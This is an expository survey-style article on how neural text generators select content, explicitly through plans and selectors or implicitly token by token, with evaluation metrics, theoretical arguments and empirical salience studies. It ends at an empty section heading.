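# Explicit and implicit content selection in neural text generation

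## Choosing what to say and choosing how to say it

Natural language generation is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with programs that write text, such as weather forecasts from sensor readings, match reports from tables of goals, and summaries of long documents. The input nearly always contains more than the text should, so a program must decide which facts, entities or passages to mention (content selection) as well as put them into fluent sentences (surface realization). Ordering comes between the two, and many systems record the chosen content, often already in order, in a content plan before they write any prose.

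### One baby, two reports

BabyTalk, a research project based at the University of Aberdeen, built programs that turn the electronic record of a premature baby in intensive care into English. *Generating Affective Natural Language for Parents of Neonatal Infants* (Mahamood and Reiter, 2011) includes two reports that the programs made from the same baby's record. Their content differs so much that rewording could not turn one into the other. The nurse's version gives the oxygen level, a blood gas result with a pH of 7.32, some drops in heart rate and a confirmed bacterial sepsis. The parents' version leaves out the sepsis and gives a weight gain from 860 to 1113 grams in a week, an increase in milk feeds from 3 to 7 ml an hour, the names of the day and night nurses, and the fact that the baby had visitors.

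Salience is how much a piece of information deserves a mention, and here it depends on the reader. The nurse's program scores events for importance and builds paragraphs around those above a threshold. The parents' program works through fixed topics and describes a trend only if parents would see it as good or stable. Anyone who disagrees with these rules can find them in the code and change them.

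Readers notice what content a system selects. In *BT-Nurse*, Hunter, Freer and colleagues tried the nurse's program for two months on a ward in Edinburgh and split the nurses' written comments into 237 segments. Of these, 185 were about content, including 109 about missing content, and only 11 were about language. Many of the comments about missing content concerned topics the program did not yet handle, such as nutrition, but even after the researchers set those aside, requests for more content far outnumbered requests for less. One nurse wanted the summary to include the size of the breathing tube because the baby was very small. The program never reported tube size, since it usually doesn't matter.

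### From pipelines to prompts

The classical account of the field cuts the work more finely. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, take six tasks from an earlier textbook and follow a heart-rate trace through them:

1. Content determination picks out what to report, here three brief drops in heart rate.
2. Text structuring puts the three drops in order of time.
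3. Sentence aggregation groups them into one sentence.
4. Lexicalisation finds words for the concepts, such as the main verb.
5. Referring expression generation settles how to identify each thing, for instance by a name, a description or a pronoun.
6. Linguistic realisation applies the grammar and produces the finished sentence.

The first task is content selection, the second is ordering, and the other four together make up surface realization in the broad sense. The boundary between content selection and ordering is not sharp. Reiter notes in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* that applied systems usually do both at the same time, which is why a content plan often fixes both the content and its order.

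For decades engineers gave these tasks to separate modules that ran in a fixed sequence, called a pipeline. A text planner selected and ordered the material, a sentence planner grouped it and chose the words, and a realiser handled the grammar. BT-Nurse works this way, with extra modules at the start that clean the sensor signals and interpret them medically. Its medical rules came from long sessions with a consultant neonatologist and a senior nurse, and a program for another ward or another trade would need new ones. Early modules in a pipeline must also make choices before their effects on later stages are known, and adding rules does not easily fix this. If a report must fit on one page, the planner has to select the facts before the system has calculated how many words they will take. Gatt and Krahmer discuss such mismatches under the name "generation gap".

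An end-to-end model learns to go straight from input to finished text, without separate stages for choosing what to say and how to say it. Mei, Bansal and Walter (2015), in *What to talk about and how?*, trained an early one on weather data in which each forecast of about 29 words came with 36 weather records, and nothing in the training data showed which records the forecaster had used. The model beat the best earlier system by 59% on BLEU, a score for word overlap with human text. It still had an internal part that weighed the relevance of each record, but it learned those weights from the forecasts alone. Large language models then made even the task-specific training optional. *Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025) describes how developers train them first on huge amounts of general text and then on examples of instructions and responses, after which a user can simply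 ask for a summary. These models write well, and people preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of earlier, smaller specialised models. But they have no separate planner that an engineer could inspect to find out why a fact was missing.

### Writing one token at a time

These language models are autoregressive. They write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the input and on everything written so far. If *x* is the input and *y* is a text of *T* tokens, the probability of the text is a product:

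$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks the most likely token or draws one at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special end token.

None of these steps is devoted to selecting content. Suppose the text so far reads "The baby is on", and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "CPAP" (a form of breathing support), 0.2 to "breathing" and 0.1 to "antibiotics". Choosing "CPAP" over "breathing" is mostly a choice of words, since "breathing support" would report much the same fact, but choosing "CPAP" over "antibiotics" changes which fact is reported. Both choices are made in a single draw. The model does assign an overall probability to mentioning the antibiotics, which is the sum of *p*(*y* | *x*) over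 every possible text that mentions them, but no step of the procedure computes that sum.

Omissions are even harder to trace to a particular step. The model could have mentioned the blood gas result at any step, and no step excluded it. The result is missing only because the model generated the end token before mentioning it.

The model may still have a plan. A network could select its facts internally before wording them, and the formula would look the same. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens. Researchers who work only with the output have to infer the choices from behaviour. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) does this by having models summarise the same document at several lengths and checking which topics remain in the shortest summary.

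Content selection is implicit when it happens only through token-by-token choices. Explicit selection is a separate, visible step before or after the writing. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2024) make the same distinction in *SPEER*, a study of hospital summaries. They describe selecting and organising in plain autoregressive generation as generally implicit, happening along with the wording.

### Handing the writer its content

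A separate trained model can do explicit selection in place of hand-written rules. In *Select and Attend*, Shen, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) objected that neural generators combine selection and wording in one black box. They built a selector that marks words in the source and a writer that can draw only on the marked words. One source text reports that the Sri Lankan government on Wednesday announced the immediate closure of schools as a military campaign escalated. With "sri lankan", "closure" and "schools" marked, the writer produced the headline "sri lanka closes schools". With "military campaign" also marked, it produced "sri lanka shuts down schools amid war fears". A user can also keep the same words marked and sample several wordings of the same content.

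Marking "Wednesday" produced "sri lanka closes schools on Wednesday", although in the source Wednesday is the day of the announcement. The difference matters little here because the closure took effect at once, but the example shows that marking only selects words, and the generator still has to relate them correctly.

Guidance is content given to the writing model from outside, as a list, a plan or marks in the source. Oracle guidance comes from the human-written reference text and is useful for training and for estimating an upper limit. Predicted guidance comes from a selection model. It is the only kind available in real use, because nobody has written the reference yet. Adams and colleagues train with oracle guidance and test with predicted guidance, so at test time the writing model depends on a list that may be wrong.

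### Adherence, coverage and faithfulness

Three measures recur in studies of guidance, and they are easy to mix up. Take ten facts from the BabyTalk record, and imagine a guidance list of five, a machine summary, and a reference text by a clinician:

| Fact in the source | Guidance list | Machine summary | Clinician's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On CPAP in 27% oxygen | yes | yes | yes |
| Confirmed bacterial sepsis | yes | yes | yes |
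| Received caffeine at about 10:00 | yes | yes, but wrongly | yes |
| Blood gas pH of 7.32 | yes | no | no |
| Heart rate fell from 157 to 141 | yes | no | no |
| Weight rose to 1113 g | no | yes | yes |
| Breathing rate fell from 81 to 38 | no | no | yes |
| Milk feeds rose to 7 ml an hour | no | no | no |
| Name of the day nurse | no | no | no |
| Baby had visitors | no | no | no |

The summary reads: "The baby now weighs 1113 g, is on CPAP, has confirmed sepsis and stopped caffeine at ten."

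Adherence is how closely the content of the text matches the guidance, measured by recall and precision. Recall is the share of the list that appears in the text, here three of five, or 0.6. Precision is the share of the text's content that came from the list, here three of four, or 0.75, because the weight was not on the list. Many studies combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.67.

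Coverage is the share of the important content that the text mentions, and in practice "important" nearly always means "in the human reference". The summary mentions four of the clinician's five facts, so its coverage is 0.8. A summary that contained exactly the five items on the list would have had perfect adherence but a coverage of only 0.6. The actual summary scored higher because it included the weight, which was missing from the list. With oracle guidance, the list and the reference contain the same facts, so adherence recall equals coverage and adding facts from outside the list can't improve it.

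Faithfulness measures whether the source supports the statements in the text. Three of the four statements are supported, so faithfulness is 0.75, the same as precision, but a different statement fails. The baby's weight lowers precision because it is not on the list, although it is true. The statement about caffeine is on the list but lowers faithfulness because it is false. The record shows the baby receiving caffeine at ten, while the summary describes the baby as coming off it.

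That false statement still counts as a success for both adherence and coverage. The usual scoring method extracts the entities from a text and matches them against the list or the reference, and "caffeine" matches "caffeine" even when the sentence about it is false. Some measures of error also miss the mistake. The hallucination rate that Adams and colleagues use counts medical terms with no counterpart in the source notes, and caffeine has one, so this summary would score zero. They recognize this problem and report other faithfulness scores as well. They also warn that a model working from a bare list may rely on the list and neglect the notes, naming the right items but getting the context wrong. A gain in coverage therefore means little unless faithfulness is checked too.

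Much of the literature also reports ROUGE, a cruder measure that scores the overlap in wording between a generated text and a human reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs. ROUGE is easy to compute and repeatable, but its main weakness is that it does not measure meaning. Against the reference sentence "the baby had caffeine at ten", the false "the baby stopped caffeine at ten" matches five words of six, while the true "nurses gave him a dose of the stimulant mid-morning" matches only "the". Stock phrases also distort the score. When Adams and colleagues had one of their models plan each sentence before writing it, the hallucination rate fell from 14.7% to 12.2%, but ROUGE-1 also fell, from 50.5 to 48.3. They attribute this partly to the model writing fewer routine sentences, such as those saying that the patient understood the instructions and will see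 a doctor in two weeks. Clinicians' summaries contain many such sentences, but the notes seldom support them.

Like ROUGE, coverage has the problem of treating a single human text as the right answer. Van Miltenburg and Lin point out that summaries of one source can differ in focus and still be correct. When a model leaves out a fact from the reference, the omission may be a mistake or a reasonable alternative, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

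Explicit selection raises two questions, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. How closely does a language model keep to the content it is given in a list, a plan or a marked-up source? And does selecting content in a separate step lead to better text than letting the model select it while writing?

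## Reasons in theory to separate the two decisions, and reasons not to

### The plan as a hidden variable

A content plan can enter the probability formula as a variable *z* that the reader of the text never sees. Shen (2022), in *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation*, writes the probability of a text *y* given a source *x* as a sum over all possible values of such a variable:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

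If *z* is a plan, *p*(*z* | *x*) describes content selection, the probability of each plan given the source *x*, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) describes surface realization, the probability of the text *y* given the source and the plan. If a plan is just a yes or no for each fact, a record of ten facts has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible plans. A system with explicit selection picks one plan and writes from it, while an ordinary autoregressive model computes neither of these probabilities.

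The two kinds of system can still produce the same texts with the same probabilities. As Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out, the chain rule of probability turns any distribution over texts into a series of next-token probabilities. So for every pair of selector and writer there is an autoregressive model with identical behaviour:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid y_{<t}, x)\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, z)$$

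Here *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> stands for the words so far. The equivalent model in effect averages over all the plans, weighting each by how well it fits those words. After "The baby is on CPAP", plans without breathing support get no weight, and the others remain possible. Separating the two decisions therefore adds no expressive power if the autoregressive model is large enough.

Planning before writing can make some texts much easier to generate. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that plans can easily produce such sentences by picking two primes, multiplying them and writing the product first. A model that completes the sentence from left to right has to factor the number, which computer scientists believe to be intractable when the primes are large. Content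 selection seldom poses this difficulty, because the model has the whole source before it starts writing. For summaries and reports, any gain from separating the two decisions probably has to come from the training objective, the data, the search for a good text, or the chance for a person to intervene.

### What a separate step could improve

An autoregressive model learns by raising the probability of each token in the human text. Every token counts equally, but only a few determine which facts are mentioned. Suppose a record has ten facts, each independently has an even chance of being mentioned, and the report is 60 tokens long. The selection then carries ten bits of uncertainty, one per fact. If the tokens carry two bits each on average, the whole report carries 120 bits, so selection accounts for about 8% of the training loss and the rest concerns order and wording. A separate selector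 is trained only on the ten selection decisions.

A small share is still a share, though. If the finished text reveals its plan, only one term of the sum over plans is left, and the loss splits exactly in two:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(z \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, z)$$

The term −log *p*(*z* | *x*) is the loss of a separate selector. A model that minimized its total loss would therefore select content as well as the best possible selector trained on the same texts. The case for separation depends on real models not reaching that minimum, and on their excess loss being concentrated on the tokens that determine content. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites findings that some tokens are much harder to learn than others. This makes it plausible that the excess loss is uneven, but the hard tokens may not be the ones that determine content.

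Separating the two decisions also lets the selector be trained without finished reports. For example, nurses can tick the facts they would want to read, and the selector can be trained on their choices. A hospital could then retrain the selector for another ward without changing the model that writes the text.

A classifier that selects facts also has a threshold. Suppose it gives five facts probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 of being important, and that these probabilities are accurate. Over many such records, three of the five facts will be important on average, and moving the threshold has this effect:

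| Threshold | Facts selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

A hospital that wants to avoid omissions can choose the setting in the bottom row without retraining anything. A decoder, the part of a model that produces the words, has no such setting. Users can ask for a fuller text or raise the temperature (the randomness of the draws), but either changes the wording as well as the content. They could also sample a hundred reports and count how often each fact appears. That would give usable probabilities, but it would take a hundred times as much computation and would in effect use the decoder as a content selector. Adams and colleagues later measured the trade-off between precision and recall on hospital summaries.

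Search is another possible source of gain, because standard generation never goes back to delete a sentence. If a report with a strict length limit opens with two sentences on milk feeds, less room is left to describe the sepsis. One remedy is to compare whole texts before choosing one. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that this is difficult because finding the most probable complete text can remain hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute.

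The most probable text may not have the most probable content either. Suppose plan A has probability 0.6, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and plan B has probability 0.4, spread evenly over 10. Each wording of A then has probability 0.006 and each wording of B has 0.04, so a perfect search over texts returns a wording of B, while a search over plans returns A. Mei and colleagues found that their weather forecasts' BLEU score on development data fell from 65.58 when the program kept only the best word at each step to 47.07 when it kept the ten best partial texts. They do not say why, and the spread of wordings is only one possible reason.

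The last advantage is that a person can read and change the plan before the text is generated, and can later tell whether a missing fact was absent from the plan or dropped by the generator. This is useful even if planning doesn't improve the quality of the text, but only if the generator follows the plan.

### The teacher-forcing argument

A more ambitious argument for planning first is that models learn planning badly from ordinary training. In this training, called teacher forcing, a model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the human text rather than from its own output.

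Bachmann and Nagarajan tested the effect of teacher forcing with a puzzle called the path-star task. The input lists, in random order, the links of a star-shaped graph whose arms run out from a centre. It also names the centre and the tip of one arm, and the model must write out that arm from the centre outwards. Only choosing the first node after the centre requires planning. The model can find each later node by looking up a single link from the previous one, because teacher forcing always supplies the correct previous node during training. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. Once a model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing about planning from the later nodes, and the first node alone provides too little signal.

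They trained two sizes of transformer (the standard design for language models) and Mamba (a rival design) on 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs they chose the right arm only at the rate of chance, about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers started the models on a random arm, the models nearly always followed it to the end. The task became easy with the same training method when the target path ran backwards from the tip of the arm.

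The success with reversed paths is the most relevant result for content plans, because the only change was to put the decisive information first. A report that opens "The baby had three problems overnight" has a similar structure, since the model must choose the problems before it can count them, although it names them later. If the model writes a plan first, it can choose the problems there before stating how many there are. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same difficulty affects stories, because an author must settle the backstory before writing the conflict that the backstory will resolve, but they did not test this.

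Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, frame the argument around a latent plan. In one of their tasks, a model must produce two "children" and then the "parent" they share, like a joke whose punchline links two earlier words. The natural plan is to choose the parent first. With *m* parents of *n* children each, a learner that finds this plan needs on the order of *m* × *n* examples. They argue that a next-token learner instead learns which children go together, and so needs on the order of *m* × *n*² examples. For 100 parents with 50 children each, that is 5,000 examples against 250,000. They argue that the next-token learner is less efficient, but don't claim that it can't learn the task.

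They compared next-token training with multi-token training, in which a model must predict several future tokens without being given the correct ones in between. On two of the four tasks, multi-token training gave a two-billion-parameter model nearly five times the rate of valid, new and distinct outputs. In a small test on news summaries, multi-token training raised ROUGE consistently but raised diversity only slightly, and only in larger models. This test is the closest any of these experiments comes to content selection, but they did not measure which facts the summaries mentioned.

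The path-star result has drawn several replies. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure but found that models also failed when they had to predict only the first node, with no later nodes that they could predict by a shortcut. The input format also mattered. Every training run succeeded on graphs with two to five arms when the links of each arm stayed in order and the question came before the graph. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got models to learn the scrambled version using ordinary teacher forcing with small changes, such as hiding some of the earlier nodes during training. Frydenlund calls the original claim and its extension to harder planning tasks "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". However, the fixes worked less well as the graphs grew.

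A model also succeeded in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), where it memorised the links of one huge graph during training instead of reading a new graph each time. It then found paths it had never seen in full. This is less reassuring for summaries, where the material is new each time and arrives in the prompt, as the graph did in the original task.

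Cao and Vempala give a more general, theoretical reply. They prove that if a recurrent network (one that carries a running memory from token to token) minimises next-token loss, no test below a certain size that examines *k* tokens at a time can distinguish its output from the training text by more than a small margin. If human reports show foresight that such a test could detect, the model's reports must show it too. But the theorem assumes that training finds the minimum, and the dispute over path-star is largely about whether it does. The theorem's bound on running time also grows faster than exponentially with *k*, so it guarantees little for a window as long as a whole summary.

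The argument from teacher forcing is suggestive at best for content selection. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) calls the path-star task an extreme case. In that task, one wrong first step ruins the answer, and nothing about a node alone shows whether it belongs in it. By contrast, a confirmed sepsis diagnosis looks important without any chain of lookups, and a report that begins with the baby's weight can still mention the sepsis in its second sentence.

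Even if the diagnosis is right, a visible plan is only one possible solution. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) lists planning before generating alongside multi-token prediction and reasoning inside the network. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) train a model that runs several steps ahead in its hidden states before it commits to certain tokens, without producing a readable plan. It substantially outperformed models trained the ordinary way on mazes and Sudoku.

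### What separation costs

In a pipeline, errors carry forward. Suppose a selector has a recall of 0.7, meaning that its list contains 70% of the important facts, and the writer mentions 65% of what is on the list. If the two are independent, the coverage that comes from the list is

$$0.7 \times 0.65 = 0.455$$

or about 0.46. Two components that each look respectable together deliver less than half of the important content. Even a perfect selector could not get more than 0.65 out of this writer. If a single model without a list covered half of the important facts, the selector would need a recall of 0.77 just to match it.

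Independence here means that the writer is as likely to use an important item on the list as an unimportant one. A good writer might do better by dropping mostly the selector's mistakes. If it used 85% of the important items on the list, coverage from the list would be about 0.60. It may also add important facts that the selector missed. Both gains come from the writer choosing content itself, so they bring back some of the implicit selection that the list was meant to replace.

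A second drawback comes from training on oracle plans. The list is always right during training, so the writer learns to rely on it, but a selector's list will sometimes be wrong. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the same kind of mismatch in teacher forcing, called exposure bias. A model trains on correct earlier words but must continue from its own when it generates text, and one mistake can lead to more. Training the writer on predicted plans removes the mismatch, but a writer that often receives bad lists learns to rely on them less.

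A model can score much higher with oracle guidance than with predicted guidance. In the headline experiments of Shen and colleagues, ROUGE-1 was 56.72 when selection could draw on the reference headline. When selection had only the source, as in real use, the score was 34.26, slightly below the 35.92 of a plain model with no selector. Testing with oracle guidance alone would have made selection look like a large improvement. The gap was much smaller for one-sentence biographies, where the right content is easier to predict. For commentary on robot football, Mei and colleagues found that supplying the correct selection raised BLEU only from 25.28 to 29.40.

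Separation can also lose context. If the writer receives only the plan, it can't determine how the facts relate, for instance whether the heart rate fell before or after a dose of caffeine. The plan could record such relations, but the more it records, the closer it comes to being the report itself. Most designs avoid this loss of context by also giving the writer the source, but the writer can then depart from the plan.

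An advantage of implicit selection is that an autoregressive model can skip a fact that an earlier sentence has made redundant. A selector that judges each fact separately may choose both the oxygen level and a second reading that adds no information.

### Training the two parts together

Joint training tries to keep a distinct selection step while letting selector and writer adapt to each other. The weather model of Mei and colleagues does this with two sets of weights. Before writing begins, a pre-selector gives each record *j* a probability *p*<sub>*j*</sub> of being worth a mention. At each word *t*, an aligner gives the same record a weight *w*<sub>*tj*</sub> for its relevance to the next word. The model multiplies the two and rescales the results to sum to one:

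$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{p_j\, w_{tj}}{\sum_k p_k\, w_{tk}}$$

If two records look equally relevant to the next word but have pre-selector probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets nine times the influence. Mei and colleagues call this a coarse-to-fine aligner. The pre-selector learns from the loss on the words and from two penalties. The first, (Σ*p*<sub>*j*</sub> − *γ*)², pushes the expected number of selected records towards a target *γ*, which they set to 8.5 out of 36 records. The second applies if no record has a probability near one.

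Adding the pre-selector raised the F1 score for selection from 60.35 to 76.28, while BLEU rose only from 63.54 to 65.58. BLEU measures word overlap, which may barely reflect better selection. But the F1 score is based on the record with the largest weight at each word, not on the facts in the finished forecast, so the simpler model may have mentioned many of the right facts even though its weights were less concentrated on the right records.

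Since these weights are fractions, every record can still influence the text a little. Shen and colleagues instead use a mask that gives each source word a one or a zero. The selector assigns each word a probability and uses it to draw the mask value at random, independently of the other words. The writer starts from an average of the selected words and can't attend to the rest. Some context remains, because the network's representation of each selected word also carries information from its neighbours.

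Training is difficult because nobody knows the true mask behind a human headline. The exact probability of the headline is a sum over all 2<sup>*n*</sup> masks, which for a sentence of 30 words is more than a billion. Shen and colleagues compare four ways round this:

- **Guessed labels.** A rule marks source words that match the headline, and selector and writer train separately. This is simple, but the rule is crude and the two parts may not fit together.
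- **Soft selection.** Each one or zero becomes the selector's probability, so a single pass is enough. The writer then trains on fractions like 0.3 but receives strict masks in use.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The program draws a mask, checks how well the writer predicts the human headline from it, and makes successful masks more likely. The signal is noisy, and the selector ended up choosing nearly the same mask every time.
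- **Variational training.** A helper network looks at both source and headline and proposes masks that could have led to it. The writer learns from these masks, while the selector, which never has the headline, learns to match the helper.

The variational method maximises a lower bound on the exact probability. With *q* for the helper's distribution over masks, the bound is

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

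The first term rewards masks from which the writer can predict the headline. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the helper's masks differ from those the selector would choose without seeing the headline.

Left alone, a selector trained jointly tends to keep nearly everything. Hiding a word the writer needs costs a lot of probability, while keeping a useless word costs almost nothing. Shen's dissertation adds a related warning that a sufficiently powerful writer may ignore the latent variable altogether. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues set a target for how much information the mask must carry about the text. Their headline results, with masks chosen from the source alone, were:

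| Training method | Source words kept | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No selector | 100% | 35.92 |
| Guessed labels, separate training | 25% | 28.17 |
| Soft selection | 25% | 20.35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25% | 35.45 |
| Variational, no information target | 79% | 36.42 |
| Variational, with information target | 24% | 34.26 |

Joint training recovered most of what separate training lost, but the selector that beat the plain model did so by selecting very little. The reinforcement-learning system scored well with a quarter of the words, but changing its mask changed the headline only about half the time, compared with 96% for the variational system with the target. Human judges rated how consistently headlines from the same mask expressed the same content, giving the variational system 0.72 and the reinforcement-learning system 0.39. They found 74% of the variational system's headlines fluent,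 compared with 83% for the model with no selector.

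## What language models choose to mention when left to themselves

A separate selector is worth building only if a language model's own selection can be improved. Researchers study that selection through the model's output, usually by changing the length limit or reordering the source and checking what the model still mentions.

### Shrinking the summary

The most detailed study of this kind is *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues asked 13 models, from the small OLMo to GPT-4o, to summarise documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They assumed that when a summary must be shorter, a model drops the least important content first. The documents were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts.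 People seldom summarise related-work or discussion sections, so the models had few human examples to imitate.

To track content across lengths, the researchers turned it into questions. GPT-4o read summaries of different lengths and proposed questions that most documents of the same kind would answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" After grouping the paraphrases, they had 58 questions, between 10 and 21 for each kind of document. A model then answered each question from the full source and split the answer into small claims, and another model checked which of these claims each summary supported. A summary's score on a question is the share of that question's claims that it supports, so a summary that supports three claims out of four scores 0.75. Trienes and colleagues call the table of these scores a content salience map. An invented map for a single trial could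 look like this:

| Question (claims in the full answer) | 10 words | 20 words | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What condition did the trial treat? (2) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| What was the focus of the study? (4) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| What was the study design? (5) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Were the results statistically significant? (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

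The map for a whole collection averages each cell over the documents that answer the question.

The real maps for trial abstracts had a similar order. The focus of the study and the condition scored high even in 10-word summaries, while study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How often a topic occurs in the collection did not explain its rank. For example, only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts mentioned them consistently. Models also differed in how much content they included. At 200 words, GPT-4o's average score was 0.81 and Llama 3.1's was 0.71, although their summaries were about equally long.

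What a model includes in a length-limited summary is only a proxy for importance. A two-word fact can appear in a 10-word summary because it is short, and a question with a long answer scores lower whenever the summary gives only the main part of that answer. Models also tend to write less than the limit allows, and the weakest models hardly follow the limit.

### How stable the choices are

Each model wrote every summary five times, with a little randomness in the choice of words. The ranking of the questions hardly changed between runs, with an average rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Trienes and colleagues also tested a program that picks sentences from the source at random, and even its rankings correlated at 0.92. Averaging over a hundred or so documents evens out the random variation in individual summaries, so almost any fixed procedure will rank the questions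 in a stable order.

A stricter test is whether two summaries of the same document contain the same claims. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between runs of the same model, it was about 0.80 for trial abstracts and 0.75 for the other documents. The choices are therefore fairly consistent, but a second run still swaps some facts for others, slightly more so in longer summaries, which have room for moderately important facts.

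Different models agreed moderately on what to mention. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more than unrelated ones, so staying with one developer does not guarantee the same selection. Newer and larger models agreed more closely with GPT-4o-mini.

Length limits can also reveal what newer models choose to mention when there is no source to summarise. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Kimi K3, on 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They compared the answers with 243 arguments that a professional debater had written for both sides. They counted an argument as core for a model if the model asserted it in at least half of its five runs at every limit from 50 to 200 words. Only 13% to 22% of the arguments were core, and between a quarter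 and a third were never asserted at any of these lengths. The core was smallest for the models whose answers varied most from run to run, so Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan treat its size as a measure of stability rather than of how strictly a model selects.

The selection also had a political lean. As the limit tightened, all eight models were more likely to keep libertarian arguments than authoritarian ones, and left-wing arguments than right-wing ones. The left-right result is less certain because only nine questions had a clear left and right side. An answer can include both sides and still lean this way, and a user who reads only one answer is unlikely to notice.

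### Comparing the choices with expert opinion

Trienes and colleagues asked 18 experts, including three physicians for the trial abstracts, to rate how important each question was for a summary on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.24 with the content of the models' summaries, close to the 0.22 for random sentences.

These averages hide large differences between kinds of document, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agreed. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.16 and differ only by independent noise, even a perfect measure of their shared view would correlate with either expert's ratings at only √0.16, or 0.40. The third column below gives this rough ceiling.

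| Document | Experts with each other | Rough ceiling | GPT-4o-mini's summaries with experts | Random sentences with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Trial abstracts | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Related-work sections | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

For meetings, GPT-4o-mini matched the experts nearly as well as they matched each other, and Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better, at 0.59. The results for trial abstracts are more worrying, because physicians agreed moderately on what matters but the model's choices were hardly closer to their view than randomly picked sentences. On the other two kinds of document, the experts agreed too little to give the models much of a shared opinion to match. For example, one astrophysicist rated the broader context of a study 1 out of 5 because experts would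 fill it in, while another rated it 4.

Some of the disagreements about trials are easy to understand. All three physicians rated the statistical results 5 out of 5, but the models' summaries covered them at a level equivalent to 2.5. Recommendations for the future scored 4.6 in the summaries but averaged 2.0 among the physicians, one of whom wrote that readers should decide such things for themselves. The low coverage of statistics may be partly due to the scoring method, because a summary that reports the main outcome but omits several secondary ones gets a low score even if the main outcome is all a physician needs.

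The experts also rated questions in general, with one example answer for each. They did not write summaries or check the models' summaries for omissions. Trienes and colleagues warn that people who rate a topic highly may not include it when they write, so the ratings are not a gold standard.

### Asking a model what is important

A simple way to make a language model select content explicitly is to ask it what is important and then have it write from the answer. Trienes and colleagues gave the models the same rating task as the experts. The correlation between a model's ratings and the content of its own summaries averaged only 0.33, and the highest, for GPT-4o-mini, was 0.56. This suggests that a model asked to list what is important may select different content than it would while writing.

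The data support that conclusion only in part. Most models gave unstable ratings. The average correlation between two rounds of ratings by the same model was 0.45, and such noisy ratings can't correlate strongly with anything. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$\frac{0.33}{\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.98}} \approx 0.50$$

The corrected figure is 0.66 for GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings were steadier. The correction is rough for rankings of so few questions, but noise probably does not explain the remaining gap.

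A bigger problem is that the models rated topics for a kind of document, while someone who wants a summary of a particular trial needs a list of facts from that trial. A model could rate adverse effects as fairly unimportant in general and still list them first for a trial in which several patients died. The ratings also don't show whether a model selects content internally before it writes. Researchers can investigate that by examining its hidden states.

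A list is not necessarily worse than the model's unaided selection. The models' ratings matched the experts' ratings better than the models' summaries did, at 0.32 against 0.24 on average. For GPT-4o on the three kinds of scientific text, the figures were about 0.49 and 0.24. This is possibly because the experts were also rating topics rather than writing summaries.

### Entities in human summaries

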